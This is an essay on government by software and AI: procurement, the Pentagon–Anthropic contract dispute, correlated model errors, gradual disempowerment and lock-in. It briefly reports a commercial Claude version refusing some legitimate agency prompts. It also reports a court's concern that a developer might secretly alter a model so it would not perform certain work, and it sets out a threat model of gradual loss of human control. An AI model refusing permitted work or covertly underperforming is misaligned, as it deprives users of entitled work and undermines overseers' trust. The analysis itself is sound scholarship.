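Unlike a statute, code can act before anyone has broken a rule. If a benefits website does not accept a form without a home address, a homeless applicant cannot submit the form and argue about it later, and no official ever has to refuse the claim. Reidenberg saw an opportunity for governments to influence technical standards early on instead of punishing people afterwards. Katyal notes that one of Reidenberg's successors applied this idea to hiring software, where designers could prevent some discrimination that a rejected candidate could never detect.

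Reidenberg and Lessig were right that code regulates, but it can do so whether or not anyone had the authority to write it. They were writing largely about private networks, whose users can sometimes go elsewhere. Colorado's code came from the state, and a poor family had no other Medicaid program to apply to.

In 2021, Karni Chagal-Feferkorn and Niva Elkin-Koren asked whether the rules that emerge from machine-learning systems are private or public ordering. People create private ordering through their own choices and agreements, while an authority imposes public ordering. In Katyal's summary, they think these rules, which they call "Lex AI", are closer to public ordering. Personalised recommendations look private because they seem to reflect what users want, but a centralised process predicts people's preferences and also helps to shape them. Unlike ordinary public ordering, however, Lex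 AI involves no general command, and its norms shift as the data changes, so they conclude that it is a type of its own.

For a public agency, half of this puzzle is easy, because a refusal from the housing office is a public act whatever produced it. The harder half is their observation that a learned system contains no stated norm for people to debate. In Anna's case, a critic can point to the row of the table that went wrong. If a learned model replaced the table, it might refuse people with irregular pay without anyone having written such a rule. The agency could still apply the test by running claims with known legal answers through the model and counting how often its answers differ.

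### Buying software and making policy

Agencies usually buy their software. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued that an agency that buys a machine-learning system also buys policies, because its designers have already made choices about goals, risks and acceptable errors. Purchasing officials are trained to ask about price and fair competition between bidders, and do not normally ask the public how many false accusations a fraud model may make. The supplier therefore makes that choice, without the reasons, evidence and public comment that administrative law would require if the agency wrote the same policy as a regulation.

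The argument is strongest for settings that the buyer doesn't know about. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. This version was set up for the general public, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic later worked with the government to fix this.

Suppliers and agencies can also write such limits into the contract. Tillipman (2026) calls this "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. A contract binds only the parties who signed it, unlike a statute, which applies to everyone and needs a public vote. Contract remedies also tend to come after the disputed use.

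### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Tillipman's main example is a dispute over who decides how the US military may use AI. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed.

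Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, among other uses. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical way to enforce them.

In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring "any lawful use" terms in every department contract for AI services. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to comply, according to Tillipman.

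On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company, though he wanted up to six more months of service while the department found a replacement. Formal designations under two statutes followed in March.

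#### The case for each side

The government's main argument is that voters elect a president, who appoints people to run the military, so a company's executives should not be able to veto lawful operations. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) criticises the department's threats but accepts much of this argument. He notes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions.

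The government also argues that a supplier with reservations is dangerous in wartime. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that it had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that this referred to a December 2025 meeting at which, in his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more generally that a military dependent on a model faces uncertainty if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

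Anthropic replied that it was describing what its product could safely do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. Anthropic also showed, and no one disputed, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it.

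The democratic argument is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. However, Anthropic's limits had no more democratic authority than Hegseth's memo, and arguably less, since an elected president appointed Hegseth and the Senate confirmed him.

#### Where the litigation stands

The two designations led to two lawsuits, with opposite results so far. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had violated the statute he relied on, which Congress passed in 2010 because it feared that an "adversary" might sabotage military systems. The morning after the date of the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei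 about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic as a hostile company.

Her finding about the 2010 statute meets the test for a parallel system. Congress wrote a rule about saboteurs, and the department applied it to a supplier that had refused a contract term.

The other case concerns a 2018 statute on supply chain security. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform certain national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work.

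The judges disagreed about the risk as well as the law. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot change a model once it is deployed, but concerns about design also apply to the next model, which only Anthropic can train. The department tests every new model before using it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained in the record why those tests would be insufficient. Even so, tests might not reveal a change that a developer had deliberately hidden.

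On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

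#### Whether Congress should decide

Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thinks neither side should set these rules. His practical argument is that a company's limits cannot restrain the government, which can buy a model from a supplier with fewer scruples. Only legislation would survive a change of supplier or president. Congress already regulates military purchases in detail, so it could specify which AI systems the military may buy and how it may use them.

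Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The terms it disclosed allow any lawful use and define the limits by existing law and policy. After a public backlash, OpenAI added that the department shall not "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman warns that this word might exempt information about Americans that the system produces incidentally, and that the department would be the first to interpret it. The rules on AI surveillance of Americans thus came to depend partly on the contract each company had signed.

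One objection is that Congress may do nothing, or may permit surveillance that Anthropic's contract had prohibited. Rozenshtein accepts that reasonable people disagree about autonomous weapons and about how much automated surveillance is appropriate. But members of Congress would at least have to vote in public. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests other public forums as well, including industry codes supervised by a regulator, with published reasons and a procedure for amendment. Such codes could suit details that change too quickly for statutes, but they seem less suitable for deciding whether a government may monitor its whole population.

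The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has drafted a clause that would extend the "any lawful" standard to civilian contracts. As Tillipman describes it, the clause would bar AI systems from refusing tasks on the basis of a supplier's discretionary policies. A supplier might then be unable to prevent its model from rejecting benefit claims without human review. The agency would gain control over its tools, but claimants would lose a safeguard unless a statute provided one.

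### Government by AI or government of AI

These cases involve both senses of "AI governance": government by AI and rules for governing AI. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that computational systems already govern people, and that many of the highest-stakes cases involve the state. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) adds that governments routinely deploy such systems without legislative authorisation. The Colorado case supports both claims if "AI" includes programs that follow fixed rules. Under a narrower definition, it is an example of government by software but not by AI.

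The Pentagon dispute is mainly about the government of AI, because the parties were arguing over the terms on which the military could use a model. Both sides acted quite deliberately, so it is not an example of an accidental regime. But the surveillance clause is a rule for a model that also affects whether the government uses that model to watch Americans.

The wrong rules in Colorado's code took away benefits that the law had granted, whereas Anthropic's contractual limits restricted the government more tightly than the law did and so deprived no citizen of a legal right. Those limits were also easier to lose, and OpenAI negotiated the terms of its own agreement in a few days.

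## Whether separately reasonable deployments add up to a system of government

In May 1959 a railway stopped running passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. The trains were slow and uncomfortable, but they were the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers. In good weather many people went by car, bus or plane instead, so the railway earned too little to keep them running. Commuters were dismayed. In *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn explained how sensible choices can lead to a result like this.

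Each traveller had decided only how to make one trip, but the railway used the sum of those decisions to decide whether to run trains at all. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes Kahn's point that if a hundred consumers each make a small choice and the market responds with a big one, they might well have rejected the big one in a vote. Kahn later proposed asking residents how much they would have pledged each year in prepaid tickets to keep the trains. If the pledges exceed what people actually spent on tickets, the market failed to that extent.

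With agencies in place of travellers, Kahn's point becomes an argument about automated government:

1. An agency that is considering new software counts the gains and costs to itself and its own clients.
2. Some of the costs fall on people when they deal with other agencies.
3. No body reviews the gains and costs of all the systems together.
4. So the agencies can produce a combined result that nobody would have chosen, even if each one decided correctly on its own figures.

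The housing office in Anna's city counted the staff time it saved, but not the childcare subsidy her family lost when another office copied the housing office's record.

Kahn's travellers lost their trains through their own choices, whereas Anna chose none of the three programs. But the travellers had no authority above them that could add up their trips and intervene. Public agencies usually answer to a council or a government that could review all their systems together, so governments could change the situation that the third premise describes.

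### An illustrative calculation

The conclusion is only that the combined result can be bad, and an example with invented figures shows what that depends on. Suppose that each agency that adopts software counts a net gain of €8 million a year. Its system also imposes a yearly cost of €0.8 million on the clients of each other agency with such software, for example because the agencies copy one another's errors. The total net gain for n agencies, in millions of euros a year, is n(8 − 0.8(n − 1)).

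| Agencies with software | Gain the agencies count | Cost to one another's clients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 6 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| 11 | 88 | 88 | 0 |
| 20 | 160 | 304 | −144 |

The total peaks at 24 with five or six agencies, falls to zero with eleven, and is −144 with twenty. Each agency counts a gain of 8 throughout.

This result assumes that every system harms the clients of every other agency with software, so twenty agencies produce 20 gains but 380 harms. If each system harmed the clients of only four other agencies, the twenty would gain 96 in total, and adding more agencies would always increase the total. If each of the 380 harms were 0.08 instead of 0.8, the twenty would gain about 130. Links between agencies might also bring benefits, for example if Anna had to send her payslip to only one office because the others could see it. The total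 would then be higher than the agencies had counted.

In the model, agencies also overlook the harm that other agencies' systems do to their own clients. If managers noticed it, they would stop adopting software at about eleven agencies, when a newcomer's gain of 8 would equal the harm that the other ten systems did to its clients. That would avoid the loss of 144, but the total would already have fallen to zero. Adoption would stop at five or six agencies only if someone also counted the harm that each new system did to other agencies' clients.

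Separately reasonable deployments can add up to a bad result without becoming a system of government, just as many reasonable car journeys can add up to a traffic jam. To count as an accidental regime, the combined systems must also function as a single rule, as when one month of unusual pay causes a family to lose three kinds of help.

### What links between agencies cost

Direct measurements of this shared harm are hard to find for public agencies, but Robodebt shows how much damage one link can do. The tax office's annual earnings figures were suitable for tax but caused great harm once the welfare department divided them by 26. Nobody in the tax office had reason to consider that harm when keeping annual records. Many other exchanges of data presumably hurt no one, so the real shared harm is probably concentrated in a few very bad links, unlike the even 0.8 in the model. If so, a government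 could remove much of it by fixing those links, without giving up the software.

Copying records also changes who suffers from mistakes. Suppose that three offices each wrongly refuse 5% of 100,000 honest households. Only 12 or 13 households lose all three kinds of help if the offices' errors are independent, but 5,000 do if the second and third offices copy the first. The offices make 15,000 wrongful refusals either way, so copying is worse only if losing three kinds of help at once does more than three times the damage of losing one. That is often plausible, because a family may be able to borrow enough to cover one missing payment but could lose its home if all three stop together.

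*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization and proposes measuring it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A result of 1 means no excess, and the result in the example of the three offices is 400.

Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision is not normally a moral concern in itself, but can become one when many decision-makers use the same algorithm or data, because the same person may then be shut out repeatedly.

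### Different programs, similar mistakes

Offices that share no records can still make the same mistakes if they buy the same program. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved a result about it that closely resembles the aggregation argument.

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor available to both. If both use the vendor's ranking, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list, so the list's errors affect both hires. Its own evaluator would have been less accurate, but would have judged independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always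 some algorithm, more accurate than the human evaluators, that each firm does best to use whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if neither firm used it. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

So firms that each act rationally in adopting the same software can make the overall outcome worse, even when the software is better than the people it replaces. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Anna's city, because the two firms compete for the same candidates, while the housing and childcare offices can both help the same family. But an independent second look is valuable in both cases, and an appeal body that uses the same program as the office below it loses some of that value.

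Systems bought from different suppliers may still fail the same people if they share components. Bommasani and colleagues tested for this and found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, with a generally larger effect for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on the method of adaptation.

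Those experiments predate the spread of chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 language models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Guessing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. On another set, with more answers to choose from, the models matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

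Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate.

The models in that study are now well out of date. If more accurate models still tend to make more similar errors, today's models may be more alike in their errors. That needs fresh measurement, though some recent evidence points the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI system that grade work against written criteria, and using each vendor's higher-tier version did not remove them.

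#### Similar models or hard questions

Models can fail the same question because they are alike or because the question is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used and accounted for the difficulty of each question. In most cases the apparent excess agreement shrank greatly, and in some it became slightly negative.

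Jo and colleagues' second experiment, however, gives a reason to doubt this. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the excess agreement almost disappeared, because a question that all these models got wrong simply looked hard. When they added models from other companies, some of which got such questions right, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible again. A measurement can therefore miss a monoculture if it includes only similar models, and they conclude that they cannot yet tell which explanation is right for the leaderboard.

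Every program rejects Anna's claim under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which one is right. If the programs share a flaw, a city could buy one from a supplier with different training data. If claims with back pay are hard for software to judge from a payroll total, a new supplier won't help much, and the city needs better data or an official who can telephone her.

### Where sameness does little harm

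Raghavan has since defended monoculture against many of its critics. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, although using many algorithms changes which ten. A candidate whom one firm rejects can also still get a job at the next, even if both use the same algorithm, because the first firm has hired someone else and the next picks from those who remain.

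This answer works well where the number of places is fixed, as it often is for public housing or popular schools, but poorly for most benefits. A job goes to one person, and in their model each person takes only one job, but a family can receive housing benefit, a childcare subsidy and an instalment plan at the same time. The number of families who get nothing can therefore rise from about 12 to 5,000, as in the example of the three offices, while the number of refusals stays the same. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture would probably exclude more people where one person can win several prizes, as with film awards. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

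They also rely on market forces to limit the damage, since a firm can profit by hiring good candidates whom everyone else's algorithm has overlooked. They cite a result that, if firms can choose their own methods, the best possible total is at most twice what the firms achieve. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. But a housing office that finds an honest family whom other offices have wrongly marked as fraudulent earns no profit and has to pay the family a benefit.

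Using the same system everywhere also has advantages. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, sending 30 applications instead of one made applicants about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same language model. A uniform system therefore gives less of an advantage to people with the time to keep applying. In public offices, it could similarly help people who don't know which official to ask for.

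Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning perhaps the most compelling. If every fraud unit uses the same model, they will all investigate the claims it scores as risky and learn little about the claims it scores as safe. Separate models would make different mistakes, so the units could learn more between them. In one of Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, groups that learned separately were better than one group that shared all its information at producing the evidence needed to identify the better of two options. An agency using a single system can avoid the problem by checking some cases at random, which it could do fairly cheaply.

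### A state that needs its citizens less

In the numerical model, a government could still step in at six agencies if it wanted to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could eventually weaken both the government's reasons to step in and citizens' power to make it do so. The paper covers much more than benefit offices, and its broader claim is that gradual adoption of AI across the economy, culture and the state could end in a permanent loss of human control, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

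They start from the claim that large social systems now serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because the systems depend on people's work. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate its citizens and avoid provoking them, regardless of its constitution. If AI did most of the work, the state would lose many of those reasons.

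Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Tax revenue could come mainly from AI profits instead of wages. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders, unlike human ones, which sometimes do. AI could also draft and interpret laws until they became too complex for people to use without its help. The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which depends less on taxing its people because it has income from sources such as oil.

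Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to check another can move the problem from one to the other. If AI takes people's wages, for instance, the state can tax the AI's owners and share out the money, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. They also note that influence between institutions can run in the wrong direction, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape policy and culture.

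This extends the aggregation argument to a loss that no agency's accounts could show. Each office that replaces its staff saves money but also removes a few people who could have objected to a bad order. By the 1980s, officials at the Dutch student grants service had already lost most of their discretion to very simple computers. There is much less evidence for the argument about taxes. By Kulveit and colleagues' own figures, workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

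#### Criticism of the argument

Some critics doubt that governments served ordinary people well even before AI. They cite a study of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002, in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. This criticism suggests that citizens had less influence to lose, and that existing institutions may be worse at correcting the problem, than Kulveit and colleagues assume. It does not refute their mechanism, because they said only that existing systems satisfy people to some degree.

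The comparison with oil states is also open to dispute. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), using data going back to 1800, found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to make countries more authoritarian. Other political scientists think one appeared after the 1970s. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a state that stops needing its citizens' taxes may still keep its existing institutions, which makes it important to establish good ones early.

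Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate how long the process would take. In the model, institutions treat human judgement as slow and expensive and keep bypassing it, until people no longer have the expertise to take decisions back. This happens within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt some common safeguards. These numbers are weak forecasts because they come from a simulation of institutions that do not yet exist. The idea that officials lose skills they don't use is more plausible, and an agency could test it on its own staff.

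### Muddling through

The political scientist Charles Lindblom would probably have disagreed that somebody needs to review all the deployments together. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that no official can list all of society's goals and work out every consequence of a policy, so officials do better to make small changes, see what happens and correct their mistakes. He thought that if one agency neglects something important, another agency or an interest group will usually defend it, and that this mutual adjustment often takes account of more interests than a central plan would.

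The poor history of central plans for public software makes this attractive. In 2002 the British government launched a single national programme to computerise the health service in England. It began to dismantle the programme in 2011, after spending billions of pounds. A city that tried to design all its offices' software at once might do worse than Anna's city.

Lindblom's method requires that somebody notice the harm and have a reason to complain. Revenue NSW softened its bank orders after debtors who couldn't pay for groceries complained to the Ombudsman, much as Lindblom would have expected. The childcare office in Anna's city has no reason to complain, because the copied record looks like an ordinary finding of undeclared income and suspending her subsidy saves the office money. Anna can complain, but she would have to work out that one office's mistake had caused her trouble with another.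 Lindblom did not claim that every interest has a strong enough defender, and people caught between agencies may often lack one.

Small steps are easier to correct when later steps do not build on them. Because of increasing returns, a shared system can become harder to leave with every office that joins. Lindblom's argument for small steps is therefore strongest for separate programs that an office can switch off, and weaker for a shared record that a dozen offices rely on.

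### Unplanned law

Judges developed the English common law rules on contracts and negligence over centuries, one dispute at a time. Few people think these rules are illegitimate because no parliament designed them. The modern civil service also grew largely without a plan. If unplanned growth were enough to discredit a system of rules, it would also discredit much of the law that people use to challenge decisions made by software.

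This reply succeeds against anyone who objects to accidental regimes simply because nobody planned them. But the common law can be corrected, because judges publish their reasons, higher courts can overrule them, and a legislature can replace a judge-made rule with a statute. In 1977 the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Paul Rubin separately argued that inefficient rules also tend to attract more lawsuits because they cost people more, which gives courts more chances to replace them.

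That pressure is weaker for automated decisions. A rule that costs 100,000 people €200 each does €20 million of damage, but each of them, like the debtors in New South Wales, has little reason to sue. Someone like Anna may also receive only a refusal, with no statement of the rule, which a losing party in court would get in the judgment.

The growth of bureaucracy is a useful precedent for both sides. The United States created many powerful agencies during the 1930s, but Congress did not pass a general statute on how agencies must make rules and decide cases until 1946. Government did not collapse in the meantime, but Congress eventually decided that all agencies needed some common rules beyond the separate statutes that created them.

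### Whether doing nothing is a choice

A legislature has limited time and can sensibly leave most decisions about software to the agencies. A defender of the present arrangement could call this a democratic choice, since members of parliament know that agencies are automating and voters could replace members who failed to act.

As with silence in general, this is a fair point about individual systems that legislators know about, but it is harder to apply to the total. Suppose a diligent committee reads the reports of all twenty agencies in the numerical model. Each report correctly states a gain of 8, so the committee adds them up, finds a gain of 160 and chooses to leave the agencies alone. The true total is −144, because the agencies also imposed losses of 304 on one another's clients. The committee had no figure for those losses, and a more careful report from each agency on its own system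 would not have supplied one.

Legislators' inaction would be much better evidence of a choice if an auditor had first reported on the links between agencies, including which records they copy from one another and how often one office's mistake leads to a refusal in another. Legislators who then left the systems in place would be accepting the combined result, and voters could hold them responsible for it. The legislators might be right to accept it, because the links could turn out to be few or mostly helpful.

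## What makes the delegation hard to reverse

Suppose that the council in Anna's city learns that the housing program misreads back pay, and votes to switch it off. Reversal can mean three different things here:

- **Legal power to stop:** some body may lawfully order the agency to stop using the system.
- **Practical ability to stop:** the agency can then do the work acceptably in another way.
- **Repair of past decisions:** the agency finds the people whom the system wronged and, as far as possible, puts them where a correct decision would have put them.

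The council clearly has the legal power to turn the program off. But the housing office receives 96,000 claims a year and has kept only 12 officials. If an official works 1,600 hours a year and each claim takes an hour, the office needs 60. Three months after a vote to turn the program off, 24,000 claims would have arrived, the officials would have decided 4,800, and 19,200 families would be waiting. If the program gets 5% of claims wrong, it would have made 1,200 mistakes in that time. A council that cares about claimants might well turn it back on to clear the backlog.

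Switching the program off also does nothing for Anna. The childcare office still has its copy of the "undeclared income" record, and the debt office has already collected her parking debt. In related work on AI agents, Timcke (2025) discusses letting users interrupt an agent at any time and separately argues for being able to reverse what it has done. Interrupting an agent does not undo its earlier actions, such as sending letters.

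Lock-in occurs when a system is so difficult or expensive to leave that it stays in use even where a better alternative exists. It mostly concerns whether an office can stop using the system in practice. An office that keeps a program because it works better than anything else is not locked in.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

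Collingridge's argument that harms are discovered late is weaker for much public software than it was for cars. Australian officials had legal advice about income averaging before Robodebt began, and the housing office could have found the problem with back pay by testing its program on last year's files. Genus and Stirling add that knowledge of similar past decisions can help people avoid big mistakes even if they know little about the new technology. The argument applies better to harms that appear only after several offices connect their systems, because no office can test for those using only its own files.

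His point about the rising cost of change applies to nearly all of these systems, including the simple ones.

### How adoption by others can trap an agency

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled how a technology can take over even if many users would have preferred another. He had set out the details in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. In the model, users arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses one of two technologies. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns.

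The model can be adapted to agencies that choose between a staffed process and an automated one. Let nA be the number of automated agencies and nB the number of staffed ones. For an agency that prefers staff, automation is worth a + s·nA and a staffed process is worth b + s·nB, where b is greater than a. The benefit from each further adopter, s, could come from shared data and better software on the automated side, or from shared training and a pool of experienced recruits on the staffed side. The agency automates anyway once

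nA − nB > (b − a)/s.

If b − a is 6 and s is 0.5, the threshold is a lead of 12 agencies. If a is 4 and b is 10, for example, an agency that sees 20 automated agencies and 8 staffed ones values each option at 14. If one more agency automates, the value of automation rises to 14.5, so the agency gives up its staffed process even though it still thinks staff are better in themselves. After that, every newcomer automates regardless of its preference, and automation's lead keeps growing.

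Small incentives work only near the threshold. A subsidy worth 1 is enough to persuade the next agency to keep its staff when automated agencies lead by 13, but not when they lead by 30, because automation is then ahead by 9.

Chance alone would take a long time to produce this result. If half of all agencies prefer staff and half prefer automation, equally strongly, it takes an average of 169 choices for one side to lead by 13. If budget pressure makes 70% prefer automation, the average falls to about 33. Lock-in among public agencies is therefore more likely to come from shared pressure than from chance.

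The result depends heavily on s, which nobody seems to have measured for public agencies. If s were 0.1, the threshold would be 60. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if the benefits of further adoption run out. His model covers agencies making a first choice, not agencies trying to leave. He thought the most common real case was simpler: people adopt a technology for good reasons, conditions change, and by then users and "ancillary machinery" have adapted to it. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways.

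Economists disagree about how often people get stuck with a worse technology. Arthur called the QWERTY keyboard "manifestly inefficient". In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence against it was thin, and that anyone who finds a much better technology can usually profit by organising the switch. Their argument is less reassuring for a housing office that has replaced its officials with an algorithm, because nobody profits from bringing them back.

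### Why politics strengthens the effect

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson contrasted politics with markets and argued that self-reinforcing processes are likely to be common in politics. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists his four reasons, all of which apply to automated offices.

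Political results depend on collective action, so one office gains little by returning decisions to staff while neighbouring offices still expect automated records. Politics also involves many institutions, and a program soon has its own budget line, contract and data-sharing agreement. People with authority can use it to gain more, for instance by writing the rules on who may challenge the system. Politics is also complex and opaque, so a family like Anna's may not know whom to hold responsible at the next election.

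Unlike markets, governments can order everyone to change at once. Arthur's working paper opens with an island where drivers settle on one side of the road and no single driver can change the convention. Sweden changed its own by law, moving all traffic from the left to the right on one morning in September 1967. The change took years of preparation, and voters had rejected it by a large majority in 1955. But a legislature that is willing to pay for a coordinated change can overcome an established system's lead when no single agency could.

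### Staff and skill

The most obvious obstacle to switching off a program is that nobody is left who can do the work. People may leave, or stay and lose the skill.

The best-known recent evidence on skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it in only some examinations. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

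The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the difference was not statistically significant. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and the later patients were somewhat younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much doctors find.

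A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before using AI and 30.0% after it was removed. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a modest loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies measured slightly different things.

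Together, the studies are only weak evidence that people quickly lose a skill when software helps them. The doctors in both studies kept performing the examinations themselves, so the results provide little evidence about benefit officers, who may stop deciding claims altogether for years.

### What happened at the General Services Administration

Staff departures are easier to document than loss of skill. Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* reports that the US General Services Administration (GSA) announced plans in April 2026 to automate a million working hours a year, after cutting nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. Other reports suggest something more modest than an agency replacing its people with software.

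Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026) describes a goal to "save and automate" a million hours of repetitive work, but does not say that the figure is yearly. Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator, said the aim was to "not replace people" but to move them to more valuable work. By June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026), Lynch put the savings from automation at about 400,000 hours. Another 500,000 came from tasks that employees had suggested dropping or improving.

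Even if the agency saved a million hours every year, that would equal only about 480 full-time jobs. Its buildings service alone has lost more than 2,500 employees, so software cannot have taken over most of their work. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2026) found that the service had cut its staff by 45% without first planning which skills it needed. One agency that uses its buildings had to delay getting rid of unneeded space because too few cost estimators remained.

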